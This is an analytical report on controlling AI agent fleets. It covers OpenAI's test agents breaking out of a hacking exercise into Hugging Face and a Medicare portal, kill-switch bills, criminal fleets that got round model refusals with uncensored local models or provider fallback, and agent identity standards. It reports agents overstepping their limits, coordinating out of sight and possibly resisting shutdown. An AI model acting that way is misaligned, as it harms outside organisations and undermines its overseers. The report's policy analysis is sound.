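Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Both are probably right, but Hugging Face still had to deal with an intrusion into its production systems.

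A declaration about the agents' limits would have been much more useful than one about OpenAI's goals. If OpenAI had declared that the agents would contact no outside company, a single visit to Hugging Face would have contradicted it, whatever the reason for the visit. A provider could check the retailer's agents in the same way, by comparing the websites they visit with the 40 suppliers' websites they were supposed to stay within. But somebody has to make the comparison, and OpenAI was watching its own agents less closely than it watches its customers' agents.

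OpenAI had a decent reason for some of this. A safeguard that blocks hacking requests would make a test of hacking ability meaningless, so OpenAI switched its cyber classifiers off. It now says those classifiers would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, but they would presumably also have flagged the agents that stayed inside the test, and so done little to identify the ones that left it. OpenAI's "auto-review" system, in which a second model examines risky actions before an agent takes them, looks more promising. In early experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI could have let a system like this raise alarms during the test without blocking anything.

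Customers get these protections, so their fleets should be less likely to do the same thing. OpenAI says the instructions and software it uses in its products can reduce its models' tendency to break into systems outside the test more than a hundredfold. That figure comes from preliminary experiments that OpenAI ran itself. Even if it is right, an honest operator can still give 1,000 agents an impossible job without realizing it.

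### Eight days to an alert

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. The table measures the delays from July 11, when the attack started.

| Date | What OpenAI saw or did | Time from start of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | About 46 days before |
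| June 27 | An alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were communicating, but they let it continue | 14 days before |
| July 5 | After another alert, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and took it offline | 6 days before |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resumed | 4 days before |
| July 19 | An alert pointed to strange activity inside OpenAI's own systems | 8 days after |
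| July 20 | OpenAI found the link and told Hugging Face | 9 days after |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public | 10 days after |

The June 27 alert prompted staff to investigate. They traced the activity to the right test and saw that its agents were using a message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. More monitoring would not have fixed that. OpenAI needed a rule about what to do when agents that are supposed to work alone start talking to each other. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't understand the significance of the message board in early July.

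OpenAI didn't end the attack either. Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. On July 17, after reading about the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had carried out the attack.

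OpenAI took nine days to recognise agents it had launched itself, on its own machines, with no customer's privacy to consider. For comparison, one witness's testimony suggests that Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign within two weeks of the first attacks, although the operators were strangers who lied about their work.

OpenAI took longer to disclose an incident in Australia. On June 18, its agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the access. It took at least six weeks to find out, then another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. With Hugging Face, it was also slow to notice but passed on the news the same day. The delay in telling the government is harder to excuse than the delay in noticing, because a government can't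 change passwords or check its records for an intrusion it doesn't know about.

### Pauses, monitors and outside evaluators

On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. By the time METR published its report in late August, OpenAI had encrypted the model and closed it even to its own researchers. It also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks that month, and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

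Those August pauses ended, but in September, after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. Late that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The pause was then still in force, with no end date, and OpenAI alone would decide when it had met that condition.

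OpenAI intends the expanded monitoring to be permanent. It wants automated systems to examine the reasoning and actions of every agent connected to tools, including those in training and tests, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Agents can break into another company over a weekend, so pausing by default is better than requiring a good reason to stop a test, as OpenAI apparently did in June.

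When OpenAI published its report on August 26, it was still extending this system and had not finished the tools to stop a test automatically if nobody answered an alert. The company says the monitors it had deployed by then would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying exactly what the agents had done, and the security team would still have had to act on the alert.

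Outside evaluators could check whether somebody does. METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents at AI companies, including whether a particular round of training caused the behaviour and whether the company's remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. In September, Anthropic committed to placing outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. An evaluator already inside OpenAI could have questioned the June 27 decision when it still mattered, whereas METR arrived more than two weeks after the attack.

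But a company can also withdraw an invitation. METR admits that while drafting and editing its report, it considered that a harsh one might discourage other companies from letting investigators in. METR stands by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of access wouldn't have to consider how a report might affect future access.

### Three bills to stop a model

A know-your-customer law would do nothing about a provider's own fleet, because the provider already knows who the operator is. Two bills introduced in the House on July 23 would instead let the government stop a model, as would a draft that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers by October.

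| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Companies that offer others a system costing over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers whose model meets the test below |
| **Who orders a stop** | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
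| **On what test** | An incident involving a system that can cause catastrophic harm | A "present or impending" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale |

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful systems. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days, and could pay up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. OpenAI's experience suggests the first requirement is worth having. The company reported shutting down everything that used the research model's family by July 23, then found another version still running and stopped it on July 29.

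In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, the bill's sponsors say it addresses the Hugging Face attack, but it might not have applied. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve a system that the company offers to others. The attack grew out of a test, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face, but the bill still wouldn't cover the unreleased model.

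The revenue threshold has a similar problem because, read literally, it would exempt a new model until the year after it earns $500 million, and the newest models are usually the most capable. Homeland Security must update the bill's definitions every year, so officials could perhaps fix this.

Semafor raised a different objection, that a capable model might resist a shutdown by copying itself elsewhere, hiding its motives or disabling the switch. This is a reason to test the switch regularly and keep it out of the model's reach, but hardly a reason to do without one. A more immediate worry for businesses that depend on these models is continuity, which TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises. In June, a government order caused honest operators to lose access to Anthropic's best models. Starting with a slowdown, as the bill allows, would do less damage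 than an immediate shutdown.

**The FRONTIER Act** would go further by letting the Commerce Secretary restrict a model's development or internal use as well as its release, according to *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

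The test for an order is looser than the word "imminent" suggests. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of the harms in the table, arising in one of several listed ways. A risk can be present when the harm is not close, as with a loaded gun in an unlocked drawer. On that reading, the Secretary could suspend a model because it could do enormous damage, without showing that the damage was close. A court might require more, but Congress could settle the question by requiring the harm itself to be imminent.

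The same threshold may be too high for accidents. Nobody has suggested that the Hugging Face attack injured 50 people or cost $1 billion, so the Secretary would have had to argue that the model might do something much worse next time. The bill would also require developers to report losing control of a model within 72 hours, even if nobody got hurt. OpenAI went public a day after finding the link, so the requirement would probably have changed little after the attack. It could have mattered on July 5, when OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over one of its internal services, if its staff had recognised that as a loss of control.

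The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier, who could see their unredacted records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. Developers couldn't put their safeguards off limits to the verifier, which OpenAI was able to do with METR under a voluntary arrangement. But the developer would still choose and pay the verifier, so the verifier's independence would depend heavily on how strictly the government enforced the bill's rules.

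Most of the fight over the bill has been about whether it should override state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Lieu would reject a bill that barred states from going beyond federal standards. In June, 203 state lawmakers opposed an earlier House draft that would have frozen state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Developers reasonably prefer one set of rules to 50, but a weak federal law that overrode stronger state ones could leave the public worse off than no federal law. On November 19, Trahan published a revised summary under which more protective state laws would survive.

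Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers as the FRONTIER Act but requires a judge to approve a suspension before it begins. This protects developers, including Anthropic, and their customers from hasty orders like the one Anthropic had just been through. A judge can act quickly in an emergency, but only after officials have learned of the danger, gathered evidence and filed a request.

None of these stop orders would have protected Hugging Face. The agents were inside its systems for about two days, over a weekend, and nobody in government or at OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Only OpenAI's staff or software could have stopped them in time. A law could do more good by ensuring that someone outside the company learned of the earlier warnings.

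By December 2026, none of the three proposals had become law. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act had gone to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Trahan had not yet turned her revised summary of it into a new text. Anthropic's proposal remained a draft. Any House bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

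Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants his bill passed before then. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it is unclear what the party will do about AI, and that the states may move faster than Congress. Lieu is also drafting a second bill, on testing, auditing and disclosure, which could cover the internal tests the first leaves out.

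## Fleets that no single provider can stop

OpenAI could switch off the model behind the Hugging Face attack because it owned both the model and the machines. *BOSSAI*, a November 2026 report by the security company Acronis, describes a fleet that no provider could have switched off this way. One man ran the attacks almost entirely on models he controlled himself, so the developers of those models had no account to close.

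### Twelve agents and hundreds of targets

The operator's system, BOSSAI, had 12 agents. Some built and maintained his software, while others looked for weaknesses and attacked. He aimed them at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including emergency services, banks, universities and military systems. Acronis couldn't tell what he wanted beyond breaking into as many places as possible, presumably for money.

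The agents collected data or gained access at about 10 organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). They took dispatch records for seven Taipei districts, with the times and street-level locations of emergencies. They also found a fire department platform that exposed patients' heart readings and ambulance video from 2018 without requiring a login.

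The agents had only scanned or queued targets in at least eight of the 11 countries, according to Reyes (2026) in *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records*. The phrase "hundreds of organisations in 11 countries" therefore makes the operation sound more successful than it was. Only nine of the 12 agents were in use, and they couldn't communicate, so the operator pasted one agent's output into another by hand. Even so, one person did a lot of damage with a fleet far too small to trigger a reporting rule that starts at 1,000 agents.

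Other small operations in 2026 had many targets. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* describes an attack in July, reportedly on Taiwan's government, that used at most eight agents at once. A Chinese-linked espionage group used a program called ARTEX to attack foreign ministries, defence companies and others, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes one hacker who used an open-source tool called Cairn against shopping sites.

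| Operation | Agents | Targets | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOSSAI | 12, with 9 in use | Hundreds of organisations | Data or access at about 10 |
| July attack, reportedly on Taiwan | Up to 8 at once | 21 government systems mapped, then other organisations | At least 85 accounts and over 2,500 personnel records |
| ARTEX | Not given | More than 200 organisations in 11 days | Activity inside 9 |
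| Cairn | Not given | Over 1,200 shopping sites | More than 100 companies hit |

ARTEX had a confirmed success at fewer than one target in 20, and the Cairn hacker at roughly one in 12. Those odds would discourage someone carrying out each attack by hand, but each successful Cairn break-in reportedly cost only about $50 in tokens. When failed attempts cost this little, an operator can do widespread harm with a few mediocre agents and a long list of targets.

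### What the commercial models refused

The man behind BOSSAI also used commercial models, which helped him build his infrastructure but refused every request to find or exploit a weakness. Chinese open models also refused, and lectured him on the law. Several commercial models asked him to prove that the work was legal and turned him down when he didn't. Asking a supposed penetration tester for proof is right, but a model in a chat can't call the client to check it, as a provider's staff could.

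He therefore ran his attacks on local models, hosted on machines he controlled, with their safety training removed. Acronis says the models were less effective and short of computing power. The agents made many mistakes and produced more output than he could easily handle. He had told them not to bother him, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they decided it was outside their task. At Taiwan's disaster-response centre, a scanning tool reported a critical flaw that didn't exist.

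So the refusals hindered him somewhat, but many of his targets could be breached without much skill. One company that supplies fire-dispatch technology had left the default password on its database. Reyes attributes the successes to weaknesses like this and to well-known techniques.

The help with infrastructure is harder for a provider to prevent. Thousands of honest developers ask a model to connect several agents to a messaging app, and a provider can't refuse them all to stop one criminal. It could look at the account as a whole. If someone keeps asking for help with break-ins while building a system to run a dozen agents, the provider should ask who authorised the work. Closing the criminal's account would have taken away a good coding assistant, but it wouldn't have stopped the attacking agents, because they ran on a downloaded model, which sends nothing back to its developer and keeps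 working after a ban.

Acronis uncovered the operation by finding the operator's own server, which looked like a badly configured development machine and held more than 90,000 files, including his agents' conversations. No provider's monitoring had exposed the operation, and a more careful operator would have protected the server.

### CyberCartel and its several providers

Many criminals still prefer commercial models, and they can protect themselves from a ban by using more than one. In October 2026, the security startup Straiker reported that a group called CyberCartel had used Anthropic's Claude, SpaceX's Grok and Moonshot's Kimi against more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. According to *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, a Claude model coordinated the work through the coding tool Cursor.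 If a model refused a job, the system passed it to Kimi. If Kimi also refused, the system ran attack code the group had written beforehand.

A ban by one provider removes only one part of such a system. According to Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*, Anthropic blocked the group's access and SpaceX was working to do the same, but Straiker was still trying to reach Moonshot. Even if all three providers had acted on the same day, the group would have kept its prepared code.

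Monitoring suffers too, because each provider sees only its own share of the requests. Suppose that each of three providers has a 70% chance of noticing its part of a campaign, and that their chances are independent. All three will notice only 34% of the time. But at least one of them will notice 97% of the time, so if that one warns the others and they investigate, the group is much more likely to lose access everywhere. (The 70% is invented, and providers that look for the same signs will tend to miss the same campaigns, so sharing would help less than this in practice.)

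Straiker could see how the group used the models together because it had material from the group's own systems. Outsiders also exposed a hacker who used Claude against Mexican government agencies for about a month from December 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026) reports that Anthropic investigated claims by the Israeli startup Gambit Security and banned the accounts. Providers shouldn't rely only on their own detection. At a minimum, each should have a public contact for such reports and a deadline for answering them, since a researcher can't help Moonshot find the accounts without being able to reach it.

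Outside reports need checking as well. Mexico's tax authority said its access logs showed no evidence of a breach, and the electoral institute said it hadn't found one either. A Tom's Hardware headline said CyberCartel stole passwords and details from over 400 institutions, but DonanımHaber says the research gives no figure for how many the group breached. According to Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026), Straiker didn't name the banks, and its claims still need independent corroboration.

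Infobae adds that Anthropic revoked a "compromised credential" linked to CyberCartel's access to Claude. If the credential was stolen, at least some of the group's work may have appeared in Anthropic's records under someone else's name.

### When the paying customer is a victim

Some operators rely entirely on other people's access to AI models. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and an attack tool sent it the tool's full set of instructions. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) explains that the tool searches the internet for AI models it can reach and uses them to plan attacks on other organisations, while the models' owners pay for the computing. The tool could run for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

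A provider's options depend on the kind of access the attackers have taken. If they find a model that a company runs on its own server, no provider is involved, and only the company or its hosting firm can stop them. If they steal a key or find an open gateway to a company's paid account, the provider has the same problem as with the key that ShinyHunters affiliates stole. An identity check would lead to the victim company, and banning the account would cut that company off while the attackers moved to another account.

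Operators have many servers to choose from. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that researchers found 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models, and that about half could carry out actions as well as write text. Criminals can also buy stolen access. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a market that offered models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60% below the normal price. Resellers replaced the banned accounts in the distillation networks in much the same way, but the stolen accounts belong to real customers.

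Symantec's discovery is better evidence of what attackers have designed than of how much harm they have done. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* notes that the decoy didn't run the attackers' tools. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests, but most came from people looking for open systems or trying stolen keys. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that Symantec doesn't say how many attackers there were or how many victims the tool compromised.

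Providers can limit the damage without deciding who the criminal is. At the $50 per break-in reported for Cairn, a stolen key with $5,000 left to spend would pay for about 100 break-ins, and one with $200 left would pay for four. A daily spending limit that customers set and can easily raise would therefore help a good deal. When spending jumps, the provider could also call the customer and replace the key.

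Ollama's developers could help with the exposed servers by making the program ask for a password by default, which it doesn't do now. The change would inconvenience some hobbyists for a minute or two, but once installed, the new version would protect many people who don't know that strangers can use their servers.

### The delay that a cut-off buys

Operators who lose access to the best closed models can switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In late 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, and the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. Those estimates are about a year old and are of general ability, so the current gap in hacking could be larger or smaller.

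The delay is counted from the closed model's release, not from the ban. Suppose a closed model with a new hacking skill comes out in January and an open-weight model matches it in July.

- If the provider withholds the skill from an operator from the start, it delays that operator by six months.
- If the provider bans the operator in May, the delay is only two months.
- If the open-weight model had caught up in April, the ban in May would gain nothing, because the operator could already have downloaded an equivalent.

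This is a reason to check operators before giving them access to the most dangerous abilities, as OpenAI does in its programme for security work, and to rely less on bans that come months later.

Some operators will fall further behind than the averages, because the strongest open-weight models are large and need expensive processors to run well. The man behind BOSSAI was short of computing power, so he probably couldn't use the best open-weight model available.

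But the gap matters only if the weaker model can't carry out the attack. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, together with a commercial model that investigators couldn't identify. Help Net Security doesn't say whether the group downloaded DeepSeek or rented it, but the developer publishes models for anyone to download. If that level of ability is enough to get inside nine organisations in 11 days, keeping a group like this away from the newest American models won't stop it.

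Defenders also have to use the time. A software company can spend a few months finding and fixing its own flaws with the stronger model, but a fire-dispatch supplier that leaves the default password in place gains nothing from the delay. Publishing a fix can even help attackers if they act before the software's users install it. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* reports that, in another campaign Acronis studied, a working attack appeared the day after the developers of Gitea, a program for storing code, fixed a critical flaw.

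### Whether enforcement only moves abusers

One objection to cut-offs is that they drive abusers from monitored models to unmonitored ones. The BOSSAI case supports this, since refusals by commercial models pushed its operator towards local ones. Displacement can also leave victims without a warning. Anthropic could alert the organisations targeted in the 2025 espionage campaign because its own records identified them. The developer of a downloaded model has no such records. Even after Acronis found the BOSSAI server, it didn't say in its report whether anyone had told the affected organisations, according to The Hacker News.

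The usual reply is that worse tools do less harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator can break into two organisations a day with the best closed model but only one every two days with a downloaded model. Over 60 days, the operator would break into 120 organisations if the provider did nothing and 30 if the provider refused service from the start. Enforcement would prevent three-quarters of the break-ins even if the operator didn't give up.

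A provider could also let the operator continue under observation and hope that the police make an arrest. With the same numbers, this would do better than refusal only if the arrest came within 15 days, because by then the operator would have broken into 30 organisations. Expecting an arrest that soon is optimistic when the criminal is in another country. The provider would also be knowingly supplying the tool for every break-in.

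The reply gets weaker as downloaded models improve. If the operator could carry out three break-ins every two days with a downloaded model, refusal would reduce the total only from 120 to 90. Observation would then be the better choice if the police acted within 45 days.

A downloaded model is a much better substitute for a leading one in some crimes than in others. The French advertising agency could have used a downloaded model to fill its fake news sites, so cutting off a spammer prevents little harm. Finding unknown flaws in bank software is much harder, so losing access to a leading model should hinder that crime more.

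Nobody has measured how many abusers move to another model and how many give up. Setting up 12 agents, finding suitable models and renting processors takes skill and patience, and the man behind BOSSAI had both. Someone who wants to break into an ex-employer's email may stop after a few refusals. Reports like Acronis' can't show how many people give up, because security companies don't find abandoned attacks.

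The effect of a ban also depends on how quickly the operator can recover. Trend Micro, a security company, studied a Russian-speaking criminal whose entire system for controlling hijacked machines fitted into three text files totalling about five kilobytes. It concluded that takedowns still work but have less impact "when attackers can rebuild faster than defenders can respond". If an operator can connect a fleet to another model in ten minutes, a ban interrupts the fleet for ten minutes and afterwards limits it only to the extent that the new model is worse.

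### Companies that rent out processors

A downloaded model still needs a computer to run on. The man behind BOSSAI rented his processors, according to Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks*, so at least one company could have switched them off. Controls on companies that rent out processors would cover some fleets that model providers can't stop.

The identity checks that the Commerce Department proposed for cloud companies might have produced a name after the attack, but they wouldn't have shown what the machines were doing. Traffic would be more useful, because a rental company can see that one customer's machines are contacting hundreds of unrelated organisations, and those organisations can report scans and password guessing to it. The company can then ask the customer for an explanation, or block outgoing connections without touching the customer's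 files.

All of this is possible without looking inside the rented machine, which should stay private in ordinary cases. A clinic may rent a server and run an open-weight model on it so that no AI company can read its patients' records. If rental companies had to inspect their customers' prompts, the clinic would lose that protection, and criminals would move to their own hardware.

Operators who run agents on their own hardware wouldn't need much of it. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at half a byte per parameter, takes up 15 gigabytes, which fits on an expensive gaming graphics card. A size threshold like the one Egan and Heim proposed for training wouldn't work here, because running a dozen agents on a model this size takes so little computing power that any threshold low enough to catch it would also catch students and small businesses.

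Operators can also divide the work between companies. If one company hosts the model and another hosts the tools, the first sees only text going to a single server, while the second sees the scanning but no sign of AI. Some hosts, known in the security trade as "bulletproof", ignore complaints. The market for stolen AI access ran on bulletproof hosting in the Netherlands, according to Techzine. Criminals can also use shell companies to get around identity checks. In another campaign, whenever someone revoked one of the certificates that made the criminals' malware look trustworthy, they got a new one through another American shell company, Help Net Security reports.

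A fleet that can move survives if it gains new machines faster than anyone shuts the old ones down. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state this condition for agents that might one day earn money, pay their own bills and copy themselves to new servers without a human operator. It applies equally when a person opens the accounts. If rental companies close two of a fleet's servers a day and the operator opens three, the fleet grows by one a day. It shrinks by one a day if the companies close four instead, or if they check new customers so thoroughly that the operator can open only one. Thorough checks on new customers and fast responses to complaints can therefore partly replace each other, which helps a company that is good at only one of them.

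In April 2026, Qu and colleagues thought agents still struggled to work reliably enough to support themselves for long. An agent has to earn at least as much as it spends on models, tools, servers and failed attempts. Hijacked access makes this much easier, because the victims pay for the model. The instructions Symantec captured included tools for locating more leaked keys and open systems, and Symantec warned that each compromise could fund the next. Neither a model provider nor a rental company can fully control a fleet like that, since its machines may belong to hundreds of people who don't know they are running it.

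## Agent identifiers and checks by the sites agents visit

Even a fleet that runs on hijacked machines has to use outside services, such as when it logs in to a bank, orders from a shop or copies files from a server. The owners of those services can refuse it, whichever model it runs on. But they first have to recognise the visitor as an agent, and they will usually want to know who is responsible for it. An agent identifier is a label or credential that accompanies an agent and links it to a responsible party.

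### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) propose three ways to learn who is using agents, and where, how and why. They present these as options that need more study, not as rules to adopt immediately.

| Measure | What it records | Who holds the information |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | That an agent is acting, and possibly which one, for whom and with what permissions | The provider attaches it, and the site that deals with the agent receives it |
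| Real-time monitoring | Possibly nothing, since software can check each action and then forget it | The provider and the site, each for the traffic it handles |
| Activity log | Selected inputs and outputs, such as each use of an outside tool | The provider and the site, in separate logs |

The simplest identifier is an extra line in a request that marks the request as coming from an agent. A more specific one points to a single agent and its "agent card", which can list the agent's goal, permissions and tools, the results of safety tests, and the people and companies behind it.

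Real-time monitoring suits rules that software can apply immediately, such as a spending limit. It can also track the combined activity of several agents. Thousands of agents moving money quickly at the same time could crash a market, even though one agent doing so may be harmless.

Investigators may need logs long after the agent has stopped running. That need is hard to reconcile with deleting prompts after 30 days, as Anthropic does by default for its strongest models.

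Chan and colleagues give the example of a regulator who receives complaints about an agent running financial scams. The following hypothetical trace adds a few details to their example.

1. A victim's bank finds the agent's identifier in its record of the payment.
2. The regulator uses the identifier to look up the agent card, which names the provider.
3. The provider searches its logs for the customer who launched the agent and the instructions that customer gave.
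4. The provider shuts down the agent, along with any other agents it started.

The third step fails if the provider kept no logs. The fourth is hard because, as of 2024, nobody had a reliable way to tell when one agent had created another.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) develop the idea of linking an agent to a legal person, which they compare to a car's licence plate and the registry behind it. They stress that this doesn't require publishing the person's name. A shop might learn only that a real person is responsible, while a trusted intermediary keeps the name in case of legal action. They also admit that an identifier is useless until other people's software recognises it.

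The 2024 paper warns that if people do most things through agents, records of the agents become records of their lives. Agents are also easier to watch than people because much of their activity passes through a few companies, and governments or the companies could abuse this. Chan and colleagues want the amount of data collected to depend on the risk, and suggest that investigators should show a compelling need, or get a third party's approval, before they see names.

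Identifiers could also concentrate power. If banks and shops accept only agents from certified providers, people will have to use those providers, even ones that keep too many records or work badly in the user's language. The paper's main remedy is voluntary standards, with free tools that let people who run their own agents add an identifier. Its model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates.

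Some agents have no provider, because the operator runs a downloaded model. Sites could refuse agents without an identifier, which would give these operators a reason to add one. But an agent can click through a website as a person would, without disclosing that it is an agent. The paper suggests asking for proof of human identity before risky actions, though it warns that agents may forge or steal documents.

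### What a signed request proves

Anyone can copy a label, so a useful identifier needs a cryptographic signature. Web Bot Auth is an emerging standard for these signatures. Suppose a shopper asks an agent to compare bicycle prices, and the agent runs in a browser on the provider's machines.

1. The provider, as the agent's host, creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the other on its website.
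2. When the agent requests a page from a shop, the host's software uses the private key to compute a signature from details such as the shop's address and an expiry time. It attaches this to the request.
3. The shop's software fetches the published key and checks the signature. Only someone with the private key could have made it, and a thief who copies it can't use it at another shop or after it expires.
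4. The shop applies its own rules. It might allow the agent to read prices, limit it to one page a second, or refuse to let it log in.

If a visitor has no signature, the shop has to guess whether it is an agent. The fraud-prevention company SEON looks at a visitor's browser, device and behaviour to recognise agents that don't sign, according to the payments news site The Paypers. Like automated attacks, customers' agents often work from data centres and move faster than people, so older software blocks both.

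A valid signature proves who runs the agent, but not why the agent is visiting, which customer sent it, or whether that customer agreed to what it is about to do. It also doesn't show that the operator is honest. A fraudster can register a website for a few dollars, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. The site being visited can then recognise and block that agent, but the fraudster can come back by registering another name.

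The company that runs the agent may also be different from the one that provides the model. The retailer in the earlier examples uses its own scaffolding, so its 200 agents' requests leave from its own servers and the provider cannot sign them. If the retailer signs them instead, its suppliers will learn the retailer's name but not which provider to complain to.

A signature from a large provider creates a different problem, because it covers so many customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider's agents visit a shop 100,000 times a day, and 50 of those visits come from a fleet testing stolen cards. If the shop sees only the provider's name, it has to accept all the visits or refuse them all. The provider could solve this by adding a code that identifies each customer without naming them. The shop could then refuse the customer testing the cards and report the code to the provider.

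Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a credential showing what an agent is can't guarantee its behaviour, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. They also found no technical standard that covers the whole chain when agents hand work to other agents. OAuth 2.0, a common way to let one program act for a user, handles a single handover well. But if a customer lets a budgeting agent read her bank balance, and that agent passes the job to a second one, the bank has no standard way to check that she would have agreed to this.

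Many companies couldn't trace their own agents that far. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% give agents their own identities. If 50 agents share a key, the company's records may show that one of them deleted a database but not which one.

### Agents inside bank accounts

In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that large American banks had detected unidentified outside agents working in customers' accounts. The customers had generally given the agents their passwords, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Her sources also described agents that contacted call centres or seemed to act without the customer's instructions.

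Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restricted them. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". But according to Mills, many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity. The alarming stories and the bank's denial are therefore weak evidence of how many agents exceeded their instructions.

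It can be hard to tell what an agent was instructed to do. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* imagines a customer who asks an agent to buy something with a credit card that has reached its limit. The agent moves money from another of the customer's accounts to pay for it. The customer wanted the purchase but never mentioned the transfer. A signature would tell the bank which company ran the agent, but not whether to allow the transfer.

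Banks have responded partly by changing their terms. Wells Fargo and Citi now say that customers who let an agent handle their money accept responsibility for its mistakes, according to The Blaze (2026). That is reasonable if the customer handed over a password despite a warning. It would be much less reasonable if the bank had offered a connection for agents with a $200 weekly limit and then let $5,000 through, because the bank can enforce a limit, while the customer can't test how an agent will behave.

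According to TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*, Charles Schwab chief executive Richard Wurster expects a daily report on how often the company has blocked agents. The report can count only the agents that Schwab recognises, so it will omit any that pass for human.

The investor David Sacks argued that banks should support the agents that their customers direct. In a post that The Blaze quotes, he said most of the activity in the Axios story was customers sharing their logins, which may break banks' rules but is "in no way" a cyberattack. He pointed to American Express, whose official connection to Muse, Meta's personal agent, lets users grant, limit and revoke access. He called read-only access a sensible interim step, but said full access with a customer's credentials was a different category of risk that banks should approach carefully.

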